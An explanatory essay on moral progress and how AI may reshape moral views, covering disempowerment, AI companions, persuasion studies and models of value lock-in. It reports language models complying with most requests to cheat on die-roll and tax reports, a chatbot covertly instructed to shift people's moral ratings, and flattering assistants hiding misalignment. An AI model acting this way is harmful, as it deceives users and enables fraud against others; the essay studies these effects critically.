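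As evidence, they point out that racism and xenophobia tend to increase in severe recessions and that people are more hostile to outsiders where infectious disease is common. They also cite experiments in which one person offers to share a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People in societies with developed markets made fairer offers. None of this proves that safety causes moral concern, since traders may make fairer offers because they have learned that fair dealing is profitable.

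Buchanan and Powell stress that favorable conditions only make inclusion possible. Campaigners still have to persuade people. British abolitionists sent freed slaves on speaking tours to show that Africans could reason as well as anyone, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons against slavery. They could reach a large public because printing was cheap and many people could read.

A debunker might say that people became kinder to foreigners because they were more comfortable, not because they understood more. But Buchanan and Powell report that hostility to outsiders goes with dogmatism and an unwillingness to examine one's own assumptions, so people who feel safe may think better. A hungry student makes more mistakes in arithmetic, but that is no reason to distrust the sums she does after lunch. We can check her sums, though. For the comparison to support moral views, we need evidence that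 people who feel safe judge more accurately, and not just more generously.

A false belief in a threat can also make people lose an inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell write that a manual in Nazi Germany told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades." Propaganda compared Jews to rats that carry plague. Since this threat was false, a critic can reject the moral view that depended on it without first showing that inclusion is good. But some threats are real, and Buchanan and Powell warn that more inclusion is not always better. For example, it could lead people to neglect their obligations to their own families.

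### How abolition could count as learning

In the nineteenth century, people almost everywhere came to believe that nobody should be a slave. Most people now think humanity learned something. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know this without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. Her answer, which she summarizes in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge the process that changed people's minds rather than the belief they ended up with. If that process tends to correct mistakes, we have some reason to think their views improved.

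Anderson names two such processes, the reduction of bias and "experiments in living", a term she takes from John Stuart Mill. In an experiment in living, people live by a moral principle and find out what that is like. Slavery's defenders had predicted that freed people would attack their former masters and that the economy would collapse, and emancipation tested these predictions.

Anderson (2015) argues in *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* that moral arguments alone, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the bias that slavery and racism had produced. One reason may be that people can accept the rule and still decide whom it covers, as the Nazi teachers' manual suggests. Anderson therefore thinks it matters who takes part, because if only the powerful design the experiment and interpret the results, their bias is likely to survive. When freed people could dispute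 the terms of their work, they partly corrected what white people believed about them.

The results of such an experiment can be hard to interpret. Sugar production fell in Jamaica after emancipation, so a planter could conclude that emancipation had failed, while a family that now grew food on its own plot could conclude that it had succeeded. Anyone could check whether freed people had attacked their former masters, but to agree on whether emancipation had worked, people first had to agree on whose goals counted.

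### Testing the signs of improvement

The simplest argument for moral progress openly assumes some moral values. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) suggests starting with plausible moral criteria and checking whether history has met them. If the criteria include freedom, abolition counts as progress. This should satisfy people who already accept the criteria, but as Smyth points out, a slaveholder could make the same kind of argument from his own criteria.

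Smyth wants signs of progress that a person could recognize without already holding the values in question. For example, people who reject modern medical theory can still see that patients live longer. For morality, he proposes looking at the conditions in which a value flourishes. He argues that belief in a natural hierarchy has generally flourished only where most people were poor, isolated and unable to express their inner lives. That would be odd if the belief were true, since no other kind of knowledge grows when people are hungry and isolated.

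The American South is an awkward case for Smyth. Its planters were well read, well traveled and increasingly rich, and they defended slavery more and more boldly. He could reply that the people they enslaved had none of these advantages. But then his sign works only if we count the thoughts and feelings of the enslaved, which many slaveholders refused to do.

Anderson's demand that everyone affected take part has the same weakness. It also excludes animals, which can't argue about how people treat them. Buchanan and Powell find the improvement in attitudes to animals especially encouraging because the pressure for it came from outside the oppressed group. If Anderson's condition is read strictly, it is hard to see how that change could count as learning.

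Agreement is sometimes offered as another sign. Smyth mentions the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that the spread of liberal and egalitarian values supports moral realism. A character in Slate Star Codex's dialogue on Huemer objects that the West spent about five hundred years acquiring colonies and only the last fifty giving them up, so an observer in 1750 would have thought history was moving toward colonization. Surveys also show countries' values diverging.

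The correction of factual errors and self-serving motives is the sign that depends least on the values it is meant to judge. A slaveholder would have agreed that a judge should not decide a case in which he has money at stake, and this sign only applies the same rule to the slaveholder. It can show that his defense of slavery had poor support. Showing that slavery was wrong still requires a moral premise, because, as Street says, people can only test some values against others. But the premise can be one that both sides accept. Most slaveholders believed that it was wrong to make a human being suffer for no good reason, so many of their arguments were about what Africans were like, and those claims were false.

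## How AI changes what people can do

AI can affect moral views by changing people's options and by persuading them. A tractor could affect a landowner's views on racial equality only in the first way, but people can ask an AI chatbot whether something is wrong and get an answer.

Suppose a woman calls her widowed father every evening because he has nobody else to talk to. If he gets an app that chats with him, her options change, because she can now skip a call without leaving him alone. If a chatbot instead convinces her that grown children owe their parents very little, it changes her mind without changing her options. To measure the effect of the app, researchers would compare people whose parents have one with people whose parents don't. To measure persuasion, they would keep people's options the same and vary what the chatbot tells them.

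In practice the two overlap. The father's app might also influence what he thinks of his daughter. Cheap persuasion is itself a new option for whoever controls the chatbot, since a company or government could hold a separate conversation with every citizen.

### If employers and governments need fewer people

States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the shift to democracy partly by industrialization, which gave elites less to lose by sharing power. Landed aristocrats had a lot to fear from voters, because a government could divide their estates among the peasants who farmed them. Factory owners had less to fear, because factories are harder to divide and the owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also needed educated workers, so they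 benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Industrialization also made it riskier for elites to refuse to share power, because it brought workers together in cities, where they could strike or riot, and governments armed them in mass armies.

If machines could do nearly all work, most of these reasons would disappear. Strikes would have no effect, and an army of autonomous weapons would need no conscripts. The owners of the machines might also fear voters more, because most people would live on welfare payments and could vote themselves a larger share of the owners' income.

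*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Even a dictator needs officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did this work, people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its owner asked. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments would adopt AI when their competitors did.

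These arguments about power also have implications for moral views. Morris thinks industrial societies came to value equality because they needed skilled workers. If so, belief in equality should lose support once these societies stop needing those workers. White racial attitudes softened most where tractors let landowners do without Black workers soonest, which seems to suggest the opposite. But planters had kept their workers by force, while Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrial elites had to offer theirs votes and schools. Machines that replace workers may therefore weaken either the motive to oppress them or the motive to make concessions to them, depending on how elites had secured their labor.

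### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which suggest instead that a government that does not need its citizens may still look after them without giving them much say.

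Political scientists disagree about whether oil prevents democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found that countries that came to rely more on natural resources did not become more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. A later reanalysis by Lall, who dealt with missing data differently, supports Andersen and Ross.

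If they are right, oil wealth mattered only once governments collected it. AI would make a country resemble an oil state only if the government depended on taxes or profits from AI. The oil studies also focus on whether dictatorships become democracies, and provide much less evidence on whether established democracies collapse. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) mentions Norway, a democracy that puts its oil revenue into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. The comparison is therefore more worrying for people living under dictatorships than for people in established democracies.

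### What the labor data show so far

Governments and employers still depend on workers. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. Many European governments also tax labor more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation would affect public finances in the European Union. If spending on public services keeps up with incomes, deficits grow, mostly because a smaller share of output goes to taxable wages. If governments freeze this spending in real terms, deficits shrink by 1.5 percent of value added. The model does not include job losses, which would further reduce tax revenue. The results suggest that European governments would run short of money before they could live on AI profits, and would have to decide whether to tax AI, charge fees or cut services.

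A fall in labor's share of income would not necessarily make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialized economies, technology that lowered labor's share would raise wages. This is compatible with the view of Kulveit and colleagues that people may get richer while they lose influence. In a simple model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Their forecast is therefore hard to test, because rising wages would be consistent with it until late in the process.

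### Objections to the forecast

A government's need for workers does not guarantee democracy. The Soviet Union needed educated workers and a mass army but remained a dictatorship. People also do not necessarily lose their rights when nobody needs their labor. Retired people still vote and receive government pensions. Someone who accepts the forecast can reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and that those workers expect to retire one day.

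*Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examines 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments weakened democracy. Unions were not key players in the resistance in any of them, and in Poland some joined the coalition behind the government. Across rich democracies, union membership was unrelated to the vote for antidemocratic parties. If workers' bargaining power protects democracy, we might have expected unions to do more to defend it. Perhaps democracy never depended on organized labor as much as that argument assumes. Or unions may have lost their power before AI arrived, as Ahlquist and Ntounias think, in which case the protection was already weak.

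Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. He says they treat technology as the main cause of social change and leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict, any of which could slow or redirect AI. This resembles the objection to the claim that options determine moral views. Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose ways to strengthen human control. They argue that resistance would become harder as companies used their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they have not shown that it would fail, and people who still have votes and jobs could use them to secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

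### Leaving the cheating to a machine

Kulveit and colleagues' point about officers who refuse orders also applies to smaller wrongs. A manager who wants false accounts needs an accountant willing to write them. If software will write them, she doesn't have to find such an accountant, and she may not even have to say what she wants.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In one of them, 597 people each watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes got 60. The researchers assigned people at random to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

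- They specified what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from. One set was honest, one inflated some rolls and one contained only sixes.
- They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

About 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose examples, and only 15 percent of those who used the dial. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those assigned to a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the machine, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

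Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that this is easier to avoid if they never have to spell out the lie. The dial may also have made profit look like a legitimate goal. The researchers got similar results when they relabeled its ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit," but those labels still offered profit as a choice. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the evidence that delegation eases people's consciences is indirect.

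In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine. They requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and did not do so significantly more often for machines than for humans. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. But many of the human agents reported honestly, even though they lost money by doing so.

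The researchers repeated this with a task in which people declared their earnings and paid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. People intended a machine agent to declare 83 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 percent. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, and the AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Giving these requests to the models instead of people would therefore have increased full cheating by at least half, even if nobody asked for more dishonesty. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions reduced compliance with these requests more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did.

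Companies have since replaced these models, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The result about the dial depends less on the model, because it concerns what people ask for. But the stakes were a few cents, and someone who misreports a die roll might not falsify her company's accounts.

Sometimes the person whose help is needed is wrong to refuse. The Dutch doctors who would not prescribe the pill kept it from women who had a legal right to it. An assistant that never objects lets people get around both the prejudiced doctor and the honest accountant.

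These experiments measured what people did, not whether they thought it was wrong. Delegating to AI might change people's moral views over time, though this is still speculation. For example, a landlord who lets software set his rents might say that he never decided to overcharge anyone, and after some years other landlords might accept this excuse. However, in the studies with written instructions, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

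AI could also give people the option of making themselves unable to cheat. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a world where people can act through an AI that always cooperates, and others can see that they use it. Some people want to cooperate, but only with partners they can trust, and the AI lets them prove that they can be trusted too. But selfish people can also see who uses the AI, and they take advantage of those users. Selfish people therefore do better and become more common, until hardly anyone wants the AI. The population becomes less moral even though no individual does. One way to avoid this outcome is for users to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to cheat. Ao and Wu have no data on real users, so their result shows only that a technology that makes people behave better could reduce the number of people who want to behave well.

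### Company without other people

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Unlike a human friend, it is available from home at any hour, doesn't have bad days and doesn't expect to be listened to in return. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others, and that AI can supply both.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, about four-fifths of companion users would still have had a close friend in person. So for most companion users, AI added to friendship rather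 than replacing it entirely.

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this does not show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people have more reason to look for company, so the loneliness may have come first, or something else may have caused both. For example, a boy who changes schools mid-year may lose his friends and start talking to a chatbot in the same month. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by surveying each person only once.

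Following the same people over time helps. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely and seems to have made them lonelier. The researchers also recorded major life events, which can help rule out causes like the boy's change of school. But they could not assign people to use or avoid companions, so a slower change such as developing depression might still explain part of the result.

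National trends are even weaker evidence of how chatbots affect loneliness. YouGov (2026) found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39 percent in September 2025 to 29 percent in May 2026, while personal use of chatbots grew. But only 15 percent of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, so this use can hardly explain most of the fall.

AI companions might change moral views by changing what people expect of each other. People learn what friends owe one another partly by letting each other down and hearing about it. Someone who confides mainly in a chatbot gets less practice at this, and may come to find her friends demanding. A companion could also change the duty to care for others. If the widowed father has a chatbot to talk to every evening, his daughter may conclude that she no longer has to call, and her brothers may stop blaming her when she doesn't.

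Most people still seem to prefer talking with other people rather than with AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who are online have social interactions with AI. When it surveyed 1,000 such users, 59 percent said they would rather talk with friends or family. In a survey of Europeans aged 11 to 25, described in Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026), nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, but 68 percent found it easy to talk about such things with friends and 61 percent with parents. But in a survey of young people in 11 countries by the youth organization Young Life, most of those who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a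 third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

In a YouGov poll described in The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*, half of Indonesians thought AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 34 percent of people in Hong Kong and 24 percent in Japan. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly less positive than those aged 25 to 34, so younger people are not always more enthusiastic. The poll measured what people expect to gain from companions, but not whether they have changed their minds about what friends owe each other or what children owe their parents. To find that out, researchers could ask the same people every few years whether it is wrong to leave a lonely parent to a chatbot.

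### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The most direct evidence that AI can change moral judgments comes from studies of persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the scenario again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios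 a third time about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be included. After the neutral conversations, the averages hardly changed.

Teng and colleagues report very large effects, measured with Cohen's d, which divides a change by how much people's ratings vary. Many psychologists call a value of 0.8 large. For the shift toward strictness, they report 1.58 right after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later (2.07 in their summary). Dividing the change by the average spread of the two sets of ratings instead gives about 0.95 both times. For the shift toward leniency, they report 0.83 and 1.05, and dividing by the average spread gives about 0.6 and 0.7. These effects are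 still substantial. Teng and colleagues also suggest that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than it looks. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. The researchers checked for this by looking separately at the high and low ratings in the neutral condition. Neither group had moved right after the conversation, so the immediate effect seems real. Two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between the two conditions, so some of the lasting change might have happened without persuasion.

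The neutral conversations were also an imperfect comparison, because participants did not discuss the scenario. Talking about nepotism for five minutes might moderate someone's opinion even if nobody tries to persuade them. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking a side.

Participants rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they did not notice the persuasion. But a person can notice that someone is trying to persuade her and still like him. The researchers also note that when people conform to others' opinions, the effect usually fades within about three days, and they suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer. Their experiment can't test this because it had no human persuader.

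It is also doubtful that the participants' moral values changed. They judged particular acts, chosen because people had rated them as moderately wrong. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager's nepotism and still think nepotism is unfair. The effect on how much punishment people wanted was weak and inconsistent. The chatbot also had secret instructions to change people's minds, so the experiment shows what a company or government could do with such a system, not what happens when someone asks an ordinary assistant for advice.

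### How far the evidence goes

The evidence on AI covers only the first steps from a new option to an inherited moral view.

| New option | Is it available? | Has behavior changed? | Have moral views changed? | Have children inherited the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an economy or a state with few workers | No | No | No evidence | No evidence |
| Having a machine cheat on one's behalf | Yes | Yes, in experiments with small stakes | Not measured | No evidence |
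| Having company without other people | Yes | Yes, according to surveys | No direct evidence | Too early to tell |

Participants in the Hong Kong experiment changed their judgments without getting a new option, so the experiment doesn't fill the gap in the fourth column, but it does make the gap harder to fill. If people who use AI companions come to think differently about friendship, the reason could be that they need friends less or that the companion told them something that changed their views. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people a companion that discusses only neutral subjects and others one that also gives opinions about friendship.

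It will take much longer to learn whether children inherit any new views. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the oldest children born since then are only four.

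## Models of the loop between AI and human values

Nobody can yet survey adults who grew up with AI, so researchers have built mathematical models of what might happen when an AI system learns people's values while also influencing them. Researchers can use these models to work out what follows from an assumption and which measurements would miss a problem, but not to predict what people will believe in 2050.

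### Predictions that change people

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. Companies usually cope with such changes by retraining the model on new data, but using the retrained model changes people's behavior again.

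A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged because it already fits the people it has influenced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when we judge each model on the people it would influence.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that these can be different models. A delivery app predicts how likely a customer is to order a vegetarian dish, and moves such dishes up her menu if it expects her to order them. When it predicts 50 percent, she orders one 70 percent of the time. Each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the real chance by 2 points. So if the app predicts 70 percent, she orders one 74 percent of the time. After retraining, it predicts 74 percent, and the real chance becomes 74.8 percent. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75 percent, where it matches how often she orders one.

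That model is stable but not optimal. Suppose the developer counts a vegetarian order as 1 and any other outcome as 0, and measures the average squared difference from the prediction. When the app predicts 75 percent, this error is 0.1875. If the app predicts 83 percent instead, she orders a vegetarian dish 77 percent of the time, and the error falls to 0.183. The prediction is now too high, which raises the error, but her orders are more regular, which lowers it by more. A developer who cares only about the error therefore has a reason to make customers more predictable.

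Repeated retraining doesn't always produce a stable model. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it, and if the app then predicts a jam, they may stay away. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the prediction swings between 0 and 1 forever. They also prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if people react weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

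A stable model can be the worst possible choice by the developer's own measure, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show with a constructed example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. With one set of numbers, retraining moves the model from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and eventually to 0. But once the developer accounts for people's reactions, the error is largest at 0. Miller et al. compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether those ideas would make sense to anyone outside.

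### Looking for what the AI did not cause

Even when a prediction matches a customer's orders, we can't infer from the match what she would have ordered without the app. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how a developer could sometimes find out. In the example, the first retraining raised the prediction by 4 points and the second by 0.8. The ratio of the second increase to the first, 0.2, is the strength of the app's influence, and the developer can use it to calculate the original 70 percent.

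Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of people's behavior that does not depend on the model. If a stable signal exists, retraining can recover its direction even when the model's influence is very strong, as long as the training method penalizes large predictions enough. For example, a video site that promotes whatever it expects people to watch might still learn which videos are better, but not how long people would have watched them without the promotion.

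The result is less reassuring for moral views. Even the ranking could be wrong if the site promotes some videos more effectively than others. And two rounds of retraining are no longer enough to separate the model's influence from other changes if people's tastes are also changing for other reasons, as moral views do when, for example, people get new options.

Much of this work also assumes that a given model always has the same effect, whatever people experienced before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes cases where people adapt gradually. Modeling values requires this second approach, because a person's values today depend partly on their values yesterday.

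### A person, her assistant and changing conditions

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of governing how AI changes a person's preferences over time. Tomašev and colleagues extend this idea to whole populations, using a model in which each person has a personal AI assistant.

Take a single value, such as how quickly a person ought to answer messages, on a scale from −1 (whenever she likes) to 1 (at once). V is the user's present view. M is her assistant's picture of that view. E is the view that would serve her best under present conditions, given what phones can do and what other people expect. At each step,

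change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about the user, w is how fast she learns from her surroundings, and α is how strongly the assistant's picture of her influences her own view. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength," but "AI influence" is a clearer name. For example, if she used to answer messages whenever she liked, the assistant may keep telling her that a message can wait even after her friends have begun to expect quick replies. The full model adds random variation and a pull toward her friends' average view.

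Now let E move steadily by a small amount d at each step. After a while V and M move at the same speed as E, each some distance behind it. The assistant's picture moves by d only if λ(V − M) = d, so

V − M = d/λ

This distance between the person's values and the AI's model of them is the alignment gap. The user's view also moves by d, so w(E − V) − α(V − M) = d. Putting d/λ in place of V − M gives

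E − V = (d/w)(1 + α/λ)

Tomašev and colleagues use d = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05 as their standard values. These give the following results for three levels of AI influence.

| AI influence (α) | Alignment gap | Distance between the person and conditions | Steps behind conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 120 |

The user ends up six times as far behind under the strongest influence as under none, but the alignment gap is the same in all three cases. When the assistant influences her, it keeps up with her values partly because it slows their change. A developer who checked only how closely the assistant tracked the user's values could not tell whether it was leaving them alone or holding them back.

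The user would not notice a problem either. In the model, she uses the assistant less as the alignment gap grows, but with the standard settings she still uses it 99.8 percent of the time at a gap of 0.02. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding part of the gap. At a gap of 0.5, she would use an honest assistant about 29 percent of the time, but she would use it about 78 percent of the time if it hid four-fifths of the squared gap.

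An assistant that learns faster does less damage. If α is 0.5 and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's distance from conditions falls from 0.24 to 0.08. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth.

They also prove that, with steady drift, more AI influence always makes people fit their conditions less well. This follows largely from the assumption that the assistant can only pull people toward their own past. A real assistant might also explain why her friends now expect quick answers, which would raise w. If it doubled w to 0.1 while α was 0.1, she would be 0.04 behind, the same as with no AI influence. To learn whether assistants slow or speed up people's adaptation, researchers would therefore have to measure the pull toward the past and the change in w separately.

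The distances in the table also depend on E moving in one direction. Tomašev and colleagues treat them as a lower bound, but in their simulations E normally wanders at random, and a person falls less far behind when conditions keep reversing. When E wanders and the random variation in people's own views is left out, the same equations give a typical distance of about 0.006 with no AI influence and 0.015 when α is 0.5, so AI influence still does harm, but much less than when E moves in one direction.

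### Sudden changes

Conditions sometimes change abruptly, as they did for American cotton planters after emancipation. To study this, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with assistants. Each person had 60 values, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about a local group. In the model, people's wellbeing depends on how well their values and their assistants' pictures fit E. The researchers suddenly moved E for the shared values by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until average wellbeing returned to 90 percent of its earlier level.

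Recovery took longer when the AI's influence was stronger. It was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, so that an outdated picture of the user strongly influenced her views. With α at 0.4, recovery time also increased with the size of the shock, but eventually leveled off.

In another simulation, E moved by 1.5 at step 30. People with an AI influence of 0.1 recovered quickly. People with an influence of 0.5 were still far from the new conditions when the simulation ended at step 150. They kept using their assistants, which shared their outdated values.

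Tomašev and colleagues describe this second group as trapped and connect the result to value lock-in, a state in which values stop changing even when there is reason for them to change. But they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in their basic model. With the standard learning rates, the equations imply that 120 steps after the shock, the average person has about 6 percent of the distance left to cover in the first group and about 37 percent in the second. The second group would reach 6 percent after roughly 350 steps, so its members change slowly but are not permanently stuck. This may be little comfort if 350 steps is longer than a lifetime, but the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts.

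One remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is to reduce the AI's influence whenever a person's values are far from what conditions require, and restore it once her values have caught up. In their simulations this works well only if the assistant also learns faster while its influence is reduced. Otherwise its estimate of her values stays near her old ones, and it pulls her back toward them when its influence returns. The remedy also requires the assistant to have access to E, and they concede that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs of it.

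### How lock-in could become permanent

A variant of the model does produce a permanent effect. In this variant, the developer trains every assistant toward a fixed set of values as well as toward its user's. If both pulls on the assistant have a strength of 0.1, with α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user ends up halfway between the developer's values and the ones that fit her conditions. She stays there as long as neither changes. Two groups living under opposite conditions would also become more alike, even if their members never met.

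*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models another route to permanent lock-in. Many people try to estimate a quantity, and each sees new evidence at every step. They also consult an AI that learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although her own opinion helped produce it, so she counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

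The group is certain to settle on a false belief if the product of three numbers is above 1: the number of users, the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and the weight each user gives the AI's belief. With 100 users, the product is above 1 if both weights are above 0.1. People may trust a source less when it draws on a larger crowd, so a system with a billion users does not automatically meet this condition.

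The models differ in how strongly the world corrects people. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, a person who is far from E always feels the same pull toward it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people's confidence grows faster than new evidence comes in, so the evidence eventually hardly affects them. Permanent lock-in is therefore more plausible for beliefs that are seldom tested in daily life. For example, people could be wrong all their lives about what they owe to animals, whereas they soon find out if they answer messages too slowly for their friends.

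Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over time among people using GPT-4 but more varied among those using GPT-3.5. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, variety usually started to fall faster. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence, because something else could have changed at the same time. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't show that people's beliefs have become impossible to change.

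### Fitting in is not the same as being right

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people do well when their values match E, and any delay in reaching that match counts against them. This has an ugly implication for the American South, where white people increasingly defended slavery as cotton made it more profitable. An assistant that had learned their values around 1800 would have slowed this shift. Under the model, that delay would count as poor adaptation, and it would be better for the assistant to have less influence.

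The model allows different groups to live under different conditions, so it could assign the enslaved a very different E. But an average over everyone would still depend on how many people were in each group. Each person's score would also depend only on how well her own values served her, so the suffering a planter's values caused would not lower his score.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish helpful changes in conditions from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values might protect people while human rights are eroding. Their equations can therefore show how fast people's values follow conditions, but not whether they should, or which values an assistant should serve.

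### When AI changes the conditions

The other main limit is that E moves independently of AI in the basic model. Two variants relax this a little. In the first, institutions gradually adjust to the population's average values, so conditions change more slowly when people's values do. If institutions adjust at a rate of 0.05, then without any AI influence conditions move at half their original speed. They move at a third of it when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. It makes the alignment gap even more misleading, because the more the assistants slow society down, the easier it is to keep up with and the better aligned they look. The gap falls from 0.01 without AI influence to about 0.003 when α is 0.5.

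In the second variant, people learn about their surroundings partly from the assistant, for example by reading its news summaries. If half of what a person learns about conditions reflects the assistant's picture of her, and α is 0.1, she falls 0.18 behind instead of 0.08, while the alignment gap remains 0.02.

The tractor and the pill moved conditions directly, but neither variant lets the use of AI do so. The extension below adds this effect, which is not part of the model by Tomašev and colleagues. Let u be the share of tasks that people hand over to AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose that AI influence is 0.1u and that conditions move by 0.002 + 0.004u at each step, because AI changes which jobs exist and whom people depend on. The numbers are only illustrative.

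| Share of tasks given to AI (u) | Speed at which conditions move | Alignment gap | Distance between the person and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
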